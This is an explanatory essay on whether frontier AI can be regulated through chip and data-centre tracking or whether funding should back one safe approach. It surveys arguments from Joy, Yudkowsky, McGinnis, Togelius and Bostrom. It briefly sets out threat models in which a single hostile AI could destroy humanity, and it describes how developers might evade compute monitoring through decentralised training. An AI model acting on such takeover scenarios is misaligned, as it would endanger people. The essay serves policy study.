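# Can AI development be regulated without draconian monitoring, or should resources go to one favoured path?

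## What is the disagreement about?

A rule against building dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) achieves little if nobody can tell who is building it. Since 2001, when the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the case in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a number of writers have argued that an authority would have to watch everyone to find out, because computers are cheap and common and programming knowledge is widespread. Many of them concluded that money and talent should go into one favoured approach, so that a safe system arrives before a dangerous one. Others answer that the most advanced AI depends on a small number of traceable chips and data centres, which governments can regulate much as they regulate other industries.

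### What it takes to build an advanced AI system

Engineers build a modern AI system by feeding examples to a large network of simple calculating units, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. Each time the network makes an error, an algorithm slightly adjusts the strength of the connections between the units. These strengths are numbers called weights, and a finished model is essentially a very long list of them. Building a model takes chips, data, methods and skilled people.

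Frontier models, the most capable at a given time, need AI chips, which are specialised data-centre processors such as Nvidia's H100. These chips supply compute, the computing power used to train or run an AI system. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by over 100 independent experts, the main stage of training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of such chips for weeks or months, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Engineers measure this work in FLOP; one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 FLOP per second at its peak, so a single chip would need about 3,000 years for a run of that size.

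The data are mostly text, images and sound from the internet, which developers filter and clean. The methods are the algorithms and training recipes. Better methods let a developer reach the same capability with less compute, which is called algorithmic progress. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research.

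These inputs differ in how easily an outsider can see them or take them away. Somebody has to manufacture, ship, house and power a physical chip, whereas a method can be sent by email. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues base their case for regulating through compute on this difference. They argue that a government can keep AI chips from a particular buyer but will find it much harder to restrict access to data, algorithms or finished models.

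A training run is the long computation in which a model learns from data. Running the trained model, which engineers call inference, happens each time someone asks it a question or gives it a task, and a single use takes a tiny fraction of the compute that went into training. An authority that wants to control training can therefore concentrate on a few large sites. Controlling use is harder, especially for an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and run. Scher and colleagues want a halt before dangerous systems exist because once a model can do catastrophic harm merely by running, the controls have to cover running too, and they become more invasive.

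The two have become somewhat harder to tell apart. Developers now get much of their improvement from refining a model after the main stage of training and from letting it compute for longer before it answers. They can also train a small "student" model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation needs a stronger model to copy, so it cannot by itself advance the frontier, but it spreads capabilities to people with far less equipment.

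### Prohibit, regulate or leave free

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin who was arguing with Yudkowsky's supporters on an internet mailing list, made an early list of the possible policies in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003). Society could prohibit AI, as the computer scientist Bill Joy had urged in 2000; allow it without regulation, which Hibbard said was the position of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and most of the mailing list; or allow it and regulate it, which Hibbard favoured. He thought prohibition was technically impossible and unregulated AI was almost certain to be unsafe, so he defended regulation as the best of a bad set of options.

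Joy's policy, relinquishment, is a decision by everyone not to develop a technology at all. Regulation ranges from a duty to file reports to a licence that a developer must hold before starting a training run.

People who would leave AI development unrestricted disagree about whether to favour particular systems. *Radical Optionality*, by Winter and Bullock, describes the libertarian position, which the policy writer Adam Thierer defends under the name "permissionless innovation". Government enforces existing laws and helps industry agree on voluntary standards, and the market settles which systems get built. Yudkowsky proposed selective support, which means funding a preferred technology to help it come first, without restricting the others. He preferred Friendly AI, the early name for an advanced AI that reliably does not harm people. He saw a practical advantage in selective support over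 both regulation and relinquishment, because it can bring its first benefits before supporters have enough political power to pass a law. *Accelerating AI* (2010), by the law professor John McGinnis, suggested a modest programme of public grants for the same goal, with panels of scientists choosing the projects, on the model of American medical research. Selective support becomes a bet on a favoured path when the resources go to a single approach or project so that it succeeds first.

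A government can regulate AI and fund a preferred kind at the same time. People came to treat the two as alternatives because the early advocates of funding believed that effective regulation was not an option.

### Five levels of monitoring

Any rule or treaty needs verification, a way for one party to check that another is complying. Verification methods fall into five levels of increasing intrusion, from paperwork to mass surveillance.

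1. Reports by developers. Companies tell the authorities about their models and about what goes wrong with them. The European Union's AI Act, for example, obliges developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. The purpose, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains, is partly to reduce the gap between what frontier companies know and what governments know.

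2. Licences for large data centres. An operator needs permission before it can run, or equip, a big computing site. In January 2025 the US government issued a framework, since withdrawn, under which cloud companies could seek "Verified End User" status for data centres abroad. To qualify, a company had to submit a plan for limiting Chinese equipment in its data centres and supply chains, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*.

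3. Tracking of all AI chips. An authority knows where every such chip is, from the factory onwards. Scher and colleagues would have governments locate the existing stock, record new production and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. In 2025 that many chips cost about $500,000.

4. Limits on research. The law forbids certain lines of work even when they involve little equipment. One candidate is research on decentralised training, which spreads a training run over many sites and so would help a developer to escape the tracking of chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogues 28 possible mechanisms for checking such prohibitions, and Scher and colleagues mention interviews with researchers and programmes for whistleblowers.

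5. Watching personal computers. An example would be compulsory software on every laptop that reports heavy computation to an authority. Scher and colleagues, who accept research limits, reject this level. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers effectively and consider it "certainly not morally desirable" to try.

The number of people affected does not rise evenly along this scale. Chip tracking affects manufacturers, cloud companies and other buyers of expensive hardware. Limits on research may affect fewer organisations, but they rank higher because they govern what a person may study and publish. Only the fifth level reaches the general public at home, and it is what the early writers meant when they warned that enforcement would mean watching everyone.

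### The two arguments in outline

The argument against regulation, in the form that leads to a favoured path, has four steps.

1. The inputs to advanced AI are cheap and widespread.
2. An authority therefore cannot see violations without watching everyone.
3. Such watching is intolerable or impossible.
4. Resources should therefore go to making a safe system first.

Yudkowsky illustrated the first step with a "lone hacker in a basement", and McGinnis wrote that people can do AI research in a garage. The third step combines a practical claim with a moral one, and either would be enough on its own. The fourth step does not follow from the earlier ones. Even if monitoring is hopeless, funding might not get the safe system built first, and being first might not protect anyone from unsafe systems built later. McGinnis partly filled this gap by suggesting that a friendly system with a head start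 could help prevent dangers from the others.

The opposing argument is just as short.

1. Frontier models need thousands of AI chips in large data centres that draw a great deal of power.
2. A few companies make these chips and the machines that produce them, so an authority can follow the chips from factory to data centre.
3. Monitoring those companies and sites reveals large training runs and leaves personal computers alone.
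4. Governments can therefore regulate advanced AI by ordinary industrial means.

Hibbard made an early version of this argument in 2003, when he pointed out that an outlaw project would have to hide its large computers. *Regulation and AI Risk* recounts that in 2015 the legal scholar Matthew Scherer based a similar case on the growing role of big companies and governments in AI research. The version based on chips is now common. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the United Nations' scientific advisers, lists compute among the most promising points at which to verify what developers do. The Astral Codex Ten post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares rules for AI chips with American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax, under which factories and pharmacies register and submit to inspection, but few people think of the result as a police state.

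The two sides start from conflicting premises, but they may be describing different periods. Yudkowsky's claim was in part a forecast that computing power would keep getting cheaper until AI came within reach of disobedient nations, then factions and finally individuals. Heim and colleagues accept that improvements in chips and algorithms make any fixed level of capability harder to police. They reply that the most capable models will probably still come from a few developers for as long as extra compute keeps making models better. That helps a regulator who worries about the most capable models at any given time, but it is much less help to one who worries about a particular dangerous ability, because an ability that needs a giant data centre one year may need only a modest one some years later.

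### Disclosure, delay and ban

Much of the argument over whether AI "can be regulated" leaves out what the regulation is for. The goal may be disclosure, delay or a permanent ban, and some of these can be achieved despite much more cheating than others.

A disclosure rule lets governments and the public see what developers are doing. The first level of monitoring may be enough for this, perhaps with some inspections to check that the reports are accurate. If a small developer files nothing, the authorities lose some information, but the reports from the large companies are still useful.

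Delay means holding back a capability for a limited time, and it requires control over most of the compute. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario of this kind called Plan A, in which the United States and China jointly track AI chips and confine them to data centres that both can inspect. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the group estimates that about 1.5 per cent of existing chips would escape. The group thinks a secret project with that share would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, so the plan can still work if it achieves its purpose in time. It cannot last indefinitely, because once academic-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous system, anyone could be hiding a few scattered machines and the two governments could no longer check on each other.

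Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. A limit on chips would have to shrink at the same rate to keep covering the same capability. Their limit of 16 H100s would become about five after one year, fewer than two after the second and less than a single chip after the third. They want a halt that could last for decades, so they also propose limits on research to slow algorithmic progress, so that no one ever needs to monitor personal computers.

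A permanent ban is the most demanding aim, because it has to hold against every developer in every country and against all later improvements in chips and methods. Yudkowsky directed his case against relinquishment at this aim. He wrote that the goal with a technology such as AI is to stop any party from developing it even once, and he saw no way to do this. The first three steps of the argument against regulation are therefore strongest against a ban and have little force against a duty to report.

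Actual proposals often combine the aims. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a US bill that would "permanently ban" superintelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). According to Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has clear rules in place, and the agency would monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. American officials could probably enforce the pause by watching a handful of large companies. The ban would have to outlast those companies and apply outside the US, and the sponsors look to export controls and international agreements for this.

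## Why did early writers think AI research could not be monitored?

The claim that nobody could police AI research began as a reply to a proposal to stop it. In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired* called "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". Joy (2000) feared three technologies: genetic engineering, nanotechnology (the manipulation of matter atom by atom) and robotics, which for him included intelligent machines. He thought intelligent robots might be possible by 2030 and could replace humanity.

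### Relinquishment and the scientists' oath

Joy proposed relinquishment, which he described as "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His model was the unilateral American decision to give up biological weapons. By his account, the US government realised that such weapons take enormous effort to create but that rogue states or terrorists could then easily copy them, so creating them would only add to the dangers the country faced. International conventions against biological weapons (1972) and chemical weapons (1993) followed.

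Joy admitted that the new technologies would be harder to control than the atomic bomb, because anyone can copy an idea but a bomb needs uranium that has to be mined and refined. Nuclear work also split fairly cleanly into commercial and military uses, and instruments could detect a test or the radioactivity it left behind. Now companies were developing the dangerous technologies for sale, and the same research served good and bad ends. Joy argued that the harder it is to tell forbidden work from legitimate work, the harder it is to verify that people have given up the forbidden work. He still called the problem "not an unsolvable one". He thought the world would need a verification regime like the one for biological weapons but "on an unprecedented scale", online as well as in laboratories, and he expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy.

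Joy wanted the ban but had already accepted that it would require very wide monitoring. His precedent, the Biological Weapons Convention, was also weaker than it looked, because it has no inspectorate and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after joining it.

Joy also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath, and to blow the whistle when necessary, even if doing so caused them serious personal harm. McGinnis later treated this oath as Joy's main way to carry out a ban and gave four reasons why it would fail. Many scientists would refuse to swear it because they did not share Joy's forecast. Governments would not let their scientists keep it because computing is important to national defence. Private industry would pay people well to ignore it. Even scientists who wanted to comply would have trouble predicting which discoveries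 would eventually lead to dangerous AI.

These are good reasons to doubt that an oath would make everyone stop, but weaker reasons to doubt that whistleblowing could work. Abstention fails if a few people carry on, whereas one unhappy employee can expose a secret project with 200 staff. Whistleblowing doesn't help against someone working alone, though, which is the case several of Joy's critics had in mind.

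The critics gave three reasons why a ban or strict regulation would fail: nobody could detect violations, nobody could write a rule that identified dangerous AI, and some countries would never join. Authors often move between these claims within a paragraph, although each needs different evidence and has a different remedy. Better inspection, for example, would not make an unwilling country join.

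### Could an authority detect the research?

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, which Yudkowsky published a year after Joy's essay, traces the difficulty of monitoring AI research to the falling price of computing. In March 2001 a single chip performed about a billion operations per second, and the figure was doubling every couple of years, a trend known as Moore's law. Yudkowsky pictured a line showing how clever a researcher has to be to build an AI. The line starts far above human ability and falls as computers improve, because a developer with more computing power needs less insight. The best AI projects of the day sit at different heights below the line, and AI arrives when the line reaches the highest of them. People usually imagined instead that AI would arrive when computers matched the power of a human brain.

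Yudkowsky expected better hardware to keep bringing AI within reach of smaller groups, even under a ban that most countries obeyed. Eventually a lone hacker could build it, and later somebody might create it by accident. He thought an accident possible with a single computer a thousand times as powerful as a human brain, or a global network a million times as powerful. A ban on AI research that left the chip industry alone would not slow this trend, and he did not believe that anyone could turn the whole planet away from computing.

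Yudkowsky wrote very little about inspectors. An inspector might well find a government laboratory, so detection becomes hopeless only once the violator is one person with ordinary equipment. This part of his case therefore depends on how soon, if ever, such a person could do the restricted research.

McGinnis argued in 2010 that a government would have difficulty enforcing a ban on AI research, even against its own residents. He compared AI with nuclear bombs, which use relatively few technologies and require substantial infrastructure and the resources of a state. There were many routes to strong AI (a machine with the general human capacity for abstract thought), he wrote, and researchers would probably discover more. Institutions no richer than colleges were also doing AI research.

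This was a fair description of AI research in 2010, but the comparison is uneven because McGinnis set *research* on AI beside the *construction* of a bomb. A physicist can do nuclear theory in a garage too, and governments control nuclear weapons at a later stage, when somebody needs uranium and a place to enrich it. The question is whether AI has a similar stage between having the idea and having the machine.

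In *AI safety regulation threatens our digital freedoms*, the AI researcher Julian Togelius (2023) argues that AI development cannot be regulated effectively without monitoring personal computers. He observes that the most impressive AI systems mostly learn by gradient descent, in which computers repeatedly make slight adjustments to a model's weights by multiplying large tables of numbers. The mathematics is at high-school or first-year college level, and any computer can do it. There are billions of computers, and a typical desktop has more storage than the largest AI models take up. To enforce a rule, some organisation would therefore need the authority to monitor what people do on their own laptops and phones and to stop whatever it considered advanced AI. Togelius calls this prospect "draconian and an absolute nightmare".

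### Can any computer run enough of it?

Togelius is right that a home computer can perform the same kind of operation as a data centre and that its disk can hold a very large model. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. But file size is not a measure of how long a model takes to train, and Togelius does not compare how many operations a home computer and a data centre can perform.

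The largest AI training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025. Suppose, generously, that a home computer with a very good graphics card performs 10^14 FLOP per second. It would need 10^26 ÷ 10^14 = 10^12 seconds, or about 32,000 years, to complete a run of that size. An ordinary laptop would take far longer.

Togelius also mentions spreading the work over many personal computers. To finish in 100 days, a developer would need about 116,000 of them running nonstop at full speed. Criminals have hijacked larger networks of computers, so the number is plausible. The connections between the machines are a greater obstacle. During training, the computers have to keep sharing their adjustments to the weights, and sending two terabytes over a home connection that uploads 100 megabits per second takes about 44 hours. A conventional training run needs thousands of such exchanges. Engineers can compress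 the data or exchange it less often, which is one aim of research on decentralised training. Even so, a project that uses 116,000 good home computers is much larger than a lone hacker's, and its organisers would have trouble keeping it secret.

The fact that any computer can run AI software therefore doesn't mean that any computer can run enough of it for today's largest training runs. The inference is closer to correct for using a finished model. Someone can download a modest open-weight model and run it at home, and an authority that wanted to prevent this would face much the same problem that Togelius describes.

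The step may also hold for training later. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, the historical trend that Scher and colleagues cite, the home computer's 32,000 years would shrink to one year after a little over nine years. If home computers also doubled in speed every two years, it would take about seven. These are rough extrapolations. Trends can stop, and a home computer would also need much more working memory than it has now. But training to a fixed level of capability could plausibly move from data centres to home computers within a decade or so, which is close to what Yudkowsky predicted.

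He did not foresee where the most advanced work would be done in the meantime. An H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022, performs about a million times as many operations per second as the chip he described in 2001, although it is a specialised processor doing simpler arithmetic. Doubling every two years would have given an improvement of only about 1,400 times. Computing therefore became cheap at least as fast as he expected, but the leading projects moved out of reach of people with ordinary equipment, because developers used the cheaper computing to train much larger models and also spent more money. Togelius himself says that nuclear treaties work because a weapons programme takes billions of dollars and thousands of people, which makes it relatively easy to track. In this respect, developing a frontier model is now more like running a weapons programme than working in McGinnis's garage.

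### Could anyone write the rule?

An inspector who could see every computer would still have to know what to look for. Michael Dertouzos, an MIT computer scientist, raised this problem soon after Joy's essay appeared. Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy* quotes him as asking whether cars are, on balance, good or bad for society. If people cannot judge an invention more than 50 years old, he argued, they can hardly decide in advance which technologies to give up. The same objection applies to funding a favoured kind of AI, because the funder also has to judge in advance which technology will turn out well.

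Yudkowsky had a narrower and better objection. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* he denied that any law could both guarantee a Friendly AI if obeyed and let a court check objectively whether a developer had obeyed it. He compared AI with nanotechnology, for which the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit group concerned with the field, had drawn up safety guidelines. One guideline was that a self-replicating device should encrypt its blueprint, so that any copying error would scramble it. An inspector can check whether a device does this. Yudkowsky thought an inspector could also check some features of a Friendly AI, though with more difficulty. But he saw no way to verify that the programmers had avoided rationalising when they explained their intentions to the system, and in his theory safety depended on such things.

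Yudkowsky compared a law on Friendly AI to a law requiring programmers to write modular code, which is divided into self-contained parts. Programmers who understand the idea will try to do it anyway, and the law can force the others only to write code that looks modular. He expected the same result for Friendly AI, because AI researchers already had a habit of advertising systems that resembled the brain only on the surface.

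He also distrusted the people who would write the rules. Nearly every proposal he had heard made some feature "unbreakable" or "nonremovable", like the robot laws in Isaac Asimov's fiction. He thought governments could in practice enforce only requirements of this kind, and that they would not work. An expert review board would help only if one of the leading projects was even less competent than the board, and it would impose its ideas on all the others. He preferred informal pressure from people who were free to judge how well a project was doing.

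However, hardly any safety law offers a guarantee, and a building code is worth having even though some buildings that comply with it fall down. Yudkowsky's argument is good against a law that tries to certify an AI as safe. It is much less convincing against a rule that only makes disaster less likely, or one that limits what people may build without trying to define friendliness. Hibbard pressed him to consider weaker rules of this sort.

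Togelius also applies the problem of definition to proposals to restrict any model with more than a certain number of parameters (weights). He replies that a developer could get round such a limit with several smaller models that communicate, or with a system that keeps much of its knowledge in ordinary text or spreadsheets. Researchers have repeatedly reached similar performance by very different methods, so if a government restricts one method, developers will turn to another. For example, a computer can plan a sequence of actions by searching a tree of possibilities or by using an algorithm that imitates evolution.

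This is a strong case against naming a method or counting weights, but a weaker one against limiting the total number of operations in a training run, because a developer who switches to another kind of neural network still has to do the arithmetic. Such a limit would fail if somebody found a method that needed far less arithmetic. Togelius may be right that this will happen, since predictions that the current method is the last one have a poor record in AI. The government would then have to revise its rule, and it might learn of the new method too late.

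### Would every country join?

The third objection would apply even if a rule were perfectly clear and everyone could check compliance. Joy had written of what could happen if we agreed as a species on where we were headed. The philosopher Max More replied in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) that six billion people would not agree to give up technologies that offered them medicine, wealth and military power. They had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even though these are terrifying and relatively easy to detect. More thought relinquishment was a utopian fantasy, and that it would become a "frightening dystopia" if governments used coercion.

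Yudkowsky made the same complaint about Joy's "we" a year later. If humanity were united enough to give up AI, he wrote, it could end world hunger more easily. He wanted to see the world give up nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses, before he would believe that anyone could halt progress in computing. McGinnis added that if the United States gave up AI on its own, hostile states would have more reason to develop it, because they would gain a military advantage.

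Several of these writers thought an incomplete ban would be worse than no ban. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had helped to alarm Joy, accepted that the dangers were real. But he argued in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil 2000) that abandoning a broad field would push it underground and leave "less responsible practitioners" with a monopoly on deadly expertise. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* argues that a ban would also take AI projects out of public view and stop academics from spreading ideas about safety, so the lead would pass to groups less likely to know or care about safety. A ban would also slow AI research more than it slowed the chip industry. By the time somebody built an AI, computing would be more abundant and building one would take less skill, but making it friendly would be as hard as ever. Yudkowsky thought that with enough computing power, humanity might survive a race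 among ten leading projects but not among a hundred.

The argument that bans favour the careless depends on the argument about cheap computing. A group that evades a ban takes the lead if the computers it already has are enough for the work. If the work needs tens of thousands of rare chips, a fringe group that ignores the law is still years behind. The serious worry is then a large state that refuses to join the ban, which is a diplomatic problem that monitoring personal computers would not solve.

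Nuclear weapons show why detection and participation should be considered separately. McGinnis cited Iran and North Korea to show how hard it is to persuade hostile states to give up nuclear arms, and said separately that international institutions cannot verify a ban on making them. Other governments knew about both countries' programmes, so the two cases are evidence about participation rather than detection. Togelius is more hopeful about nuclear treaties, which he thinks have kept the risk of nuclear war much lower than it would be if more countries had the bomb. Joy's critics were probably right that a ban would not hold everywhere, but an imperfect ban might still be worth having.

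Some writers who rejected relinquishment still supported monitoring. Kurzweil wanted researchers to give up particular dangerous designs, such as machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment, and he supported oversight by regulators and "computer-assisted surveillance" by the police. He and Joy disagreed mainly about how broad the prohibitions should be. Like Kurzweil, More accepted narrow restrictions, but he thought that less cautious developers would ignore even those, and he wanted open societies to stay ahead.

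### Which premises can change?

Two of the premises are permanent. People can copy ideas freely, as Joy said, and a general-purpose computer can carry out any method that another computer can, given enough time and memory. New facts about chips are also unlikely to change Togelius's horror at the monitoring of personal computers, since it is a judgement about what makes a society worth living in. But he weighs it against a danger he considers imaginary, and a reader who takes the danger seriously could share his values and still accept more monitoring than he would.

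The rest depends on circumstances. The number of chips a developer needs can rise or fall, and so can the number of companies able to make them. A court's ability to check that an AI is safe depends on what scientists know how to test, which was almost nothing in 2001. Cooperation between states depends on who governs them and what they fear. McGinnis acknowledged this when he wrote that prohibitions were certain to fail "at least under current technology and current geopolitics", but people can easily drop that qualification when they repeat the argument.

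Yudkowsky kept the argument but later stated its condition more precisely. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he wrote that humanity cannot simply decide not to build dangerous AI, because "GPUs are everywhere" (graphics processing units, the type of chip that includes the H100) and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He guessed that two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five others could too. Even if all the powerful developers held back together, he argued, they would only delay the danger unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide. He had treated such a halt as out of the question in 2001, but by 2023 he was calling on governments to restrict and track GPUs.

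## What was the case for backing one favoured path?

Writers who thought that nobody could stop AI research still believed that people could influence which kind of AI arrived first.

### Choosing what comes first

In less than a page of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky argued for selective support. He wrote that anyone who wants to change the relative speed of two technologies should almost always pick the one they like and try to accelerate it. Even a single donor can do this by funding one more researcher, whatever everyone else thinks, while a campaign for a ban achieves little until it can pass a law.

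The Singularity Institute followed this strategy by starting its own Friendly AI project. It also tried to persuade other projects to adopt Friendly AI, and it spread its theory as widely as it could. Only its own project was a bet on a single project. The other two efforts could have helped even if somebody else built the first advanced AI.

Yudkowsky thought people underrated this approach because it accepts some risk. In an example with invented numbers, he compared a plan that has a 5 per cent chance of avoiding a danger to humanity's survival, but a 90 per cent risk of disaster if it fails, with a plan that accepts a 20 per cent risk from the start. The first plan's overall risk is 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86 per cent, even though it may feel safer. Selective support beats a ban in this example only because he gave the first plan such a small chance of working. If a ban had an 80 per cent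 chance of working, its overall risk would be 18 per cent, slightly lower than the second plan's.

He also compared risks to decide which technology to speed up. He wanted AI to come before advanced nanotechnology because a Friendly AI would help people handle nanotechnology, whereas success with nanotechnology would do much less to make AI safe.

At about the same time, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a broader principle called differential technological development. It means trying to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. In biology, for example, governments could promote vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. Bostrom also thought superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, should arrive fairly early, because people would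 have to face its dangers at some point anyway and it could help them with other dangers.

Bostrom saw a role for enforcement alongside backing a favoured path. He counted surveillance among the technologies worth promoting, partly because it would make necessary rules easier to enforce. He also thought that states might have to use force against a country that refused controls on advanced nanotechnology. He thought a watertight ban would be exceedingly difficult, at least for technologies that need no rare materials or large factories. That qualification matters for AI because frontier systems now need chips from very large factories.

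Choosing the right order is hard. The essay *Differential technological development* describes an attempt to use survey results to work out whether faster progress in AI would make human extinction more or less likely. Its author found that faster progress could easily reduce the total risk, but that different estimates of a few very uncertain quantities would reverse the answer.

For example, suppose AI carries a 30 per cent risk of extinction and nanotechnology a 10 per cent risk, and a successful AI removes the risk from nanotechnology. If AI comes first, humanity has a 70 per cent chance of surviving. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both, and its chance is 0.9 × 0.7, or 63 per cent. But if researchers use the extra years to cut the risk from AI to 20 per cent, the chance becomes 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 per cent, and it is better for AI to come second. The best order therefore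 depends on how much safer delay makes AI.

### Why Yudkowsky thought delay would not help

Yudkowsky expected delay to make AI more dangerous, because faster computers would make AI easier to build but no easier to make friendly. He considered friendliness a problem of design and understanding.

He thought that with the computing power available in 2001, building an AI would take more genius than making it friendly, so anyone who could build one could probably also make it friendly. As computers improved, building an AI would eventually take much less skill than making it friendly, and a developer could then succeed without understanding how to make the result safe. Humanity would have to hope that a workable theory of friendliness had already spread among AI researchers. Faster computers would also let a new AI improve itself more quickly. He concluded that the best time to create a Friendly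 AI was "shortly after the first point where AI becomes computationally feasible".

This is a good argument for starting safety research early but a weaker one for building AI early, because computing power isn't the only thing that changes over time. If people spend an extra ten years studying how to make AI safe, they may understand the problem much better, even though faster computers haven't directly helped them. Delay is useful if this understanding grows quickly enough to offset the growing number of people who can build a dangerous system. Researchers can also now experiment on capable AI systems, which nobody could do in 2001.

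### McGinnis's public grants

Yudkowsky expected private supporters to pay for the favoured technology. McGinnis disagreed with the Singularity Institute, which he thought wanted the government to stay out of AI. He believed that friendly AI was possible but not certain to win by itself, so public money would be useful in giving it "the momentum to triumph over potentially less friendly versions".

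He chose grants because he thought the government knew too little to use other methods. Officials could not write clear requirements for a friendly AI project, and a prize was hard to offer without a clear definition of the finished product. He would therefore have panels of computer scientists and cognitive scientists choose projects that both advanced AI and included suitable safeguards. The government would expand the programme only after the grants had demonstrably advanced the goals of friendly AI.

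The head start McGinnis hoped for was in calculating power, and he admitted that the plan was not guaranteed to work. He also favoured public support because AI could help governments analyse the effects of other fast-moving technologies, such as biotechnology, and this reason did not depend on winning a race.

However, a modest programme is unlikely to produce a lead in computing power when private companies and armed forces are spending far more. McGinnis himself wanted the United States to keep developing AI for the battlefield. Panels would also divide the money among several projects, which protects the public if one turns out to be a mistake but leaves each with less. Concentrating the money would give one project a better chance of leading, but a wrong choice would do more harm.

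### Local, majoritarian and unanimous strategies

Yudkowsky (2008) developed the argument further in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, where he sorted strategies by how many people have to cooperate. A local strategy needs only one group with enough talent, determination and money for a particular task. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of a large body, such as a legislature or the countries of the world. A unanimous strategy needs everyone, because a single defector can ruin it.

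In this scheme, speeding up a good technology is a local strategy, while slowing down a dangerous one is a majoritarian one. Halting a dangerous technology completely usually requires unanimity, which Yudkowsky considered impossible. He accepted that political movements sometimes succeed, but they take decades, a lot of work and some luck. He wrote that raising a hundred million dollars is also difficult, but vastly easier than bringing about global political change.

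The easier strategy is not always one that can work. Yudkowsky thought this depended on how powerful a single AI could become, and he considered several possibilities, including these:

| What a hostile AI could do | What friendly AIs could do | What people would need to do |
|---|---|---|
| It could not cause a global catastrophe alone | A friendly majority could protect people from a hostile minority | Get most developers to build friendly AI (majoritarian) |
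| The first to pass some threshold of intelligence could destroy humanity | The first to pass the threshold could prevent later disasters | Make sure that the first one is friendly (local) |
| Any sufficiently powerful one could destroy humanity, despite friendly AIs | They could not stop people from building more AIs | Get every developer to hold back (unanimous) |

Yudkowsky thought ordinary law could help if only most AIs, rather than all, had to be friendly. Legislation could require researchers to publish their safety strategies, or penalise them if their systems caused damage. These rules would not prevent every mistake, but they might prevent enough of them.

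He thought the local case more likely because he expected AI to make sharp jumps in intelligence. The first system past the threshold could then settle the future before anyone else caught up, which he called the first-mover effect. The advantage was that somebody had to get Friendly AI right only once and in one place, but they had to do it on the first try, before anyone built an AI to a lower standard. If the sharp jumps did not happen, he thought it should be possible to switch to making a majority of AIs friendly.

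The case for a favoured path therefore depends on a forecast of how fast AI will progress, as well as on pessimism about enforcement. Under Yudkowsky's own scheme, laws that most developers will obey matter much more if AI improves gradually and many developers stay close in capability.

### Recognising the safe approach

Even if the forecast is right and the first advanced AI will decide everything, funders would have to recognise a safe approach before anyone has built it in order to pick the right project.

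Yudkowsky's own work shows how difficult this is. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he recalls realising in late 2002 how mistaken his 1997 AI proposals were. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) soon replaced the account of friendliness in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, which was published between those dates. He joked that the new version should last until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight, and then added that the insight had taken two days.

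Yudkowsky gave up the definition in his 2001 theory within three years. A researcher ought to change his mind when he finds a mistake, but a donor who had funded the theory rather than Yudkowsky himself would have paid for the abandoned definition and not for the corrections.

More than a decade later, specialists still had no single favoured path. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) surveyed proposals for dealing with AI that matches or exceeds human ability across many fields. For the long term, they thought the most promising approaches were systems that learn human values and systems built on human-like designs. Their five choices for the medium term included regulation, although Sotala worked at Yudkowsky's institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

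McGinnis's expert panels would probably choose better than officials, but they would face the same uncertainty. He wanted the programme to grow once there was proof that it advanced friendly AI. Without a clear definition of friendly AI, the panels would have trouble deciding what counted as proof.

In 2001 Yudkowsky warned that trying to make any one theory the official favourite, including his own, would be "poisonous to continued progress in Friendly AI", because political influence would replace the free exchange of ideas. He was arguing against regulation, and private donors, unlike regulators, cannot force anyone to adopt a theory. But if most of the money in a small field goes to one theory, researchers have a strong reason to work on it whether or not they believe it. His warning therefore also applies to a large fund for a favoured path, particularly if the government runs it.

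### What money can buy, and how quickly

Concentrated funding helps only if money makes the safe project faster. MIRI's staff described a plan to use money this way in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). They wanted to bring together people who could map the remaining theoretical problems, then find enough money to fund work on them.

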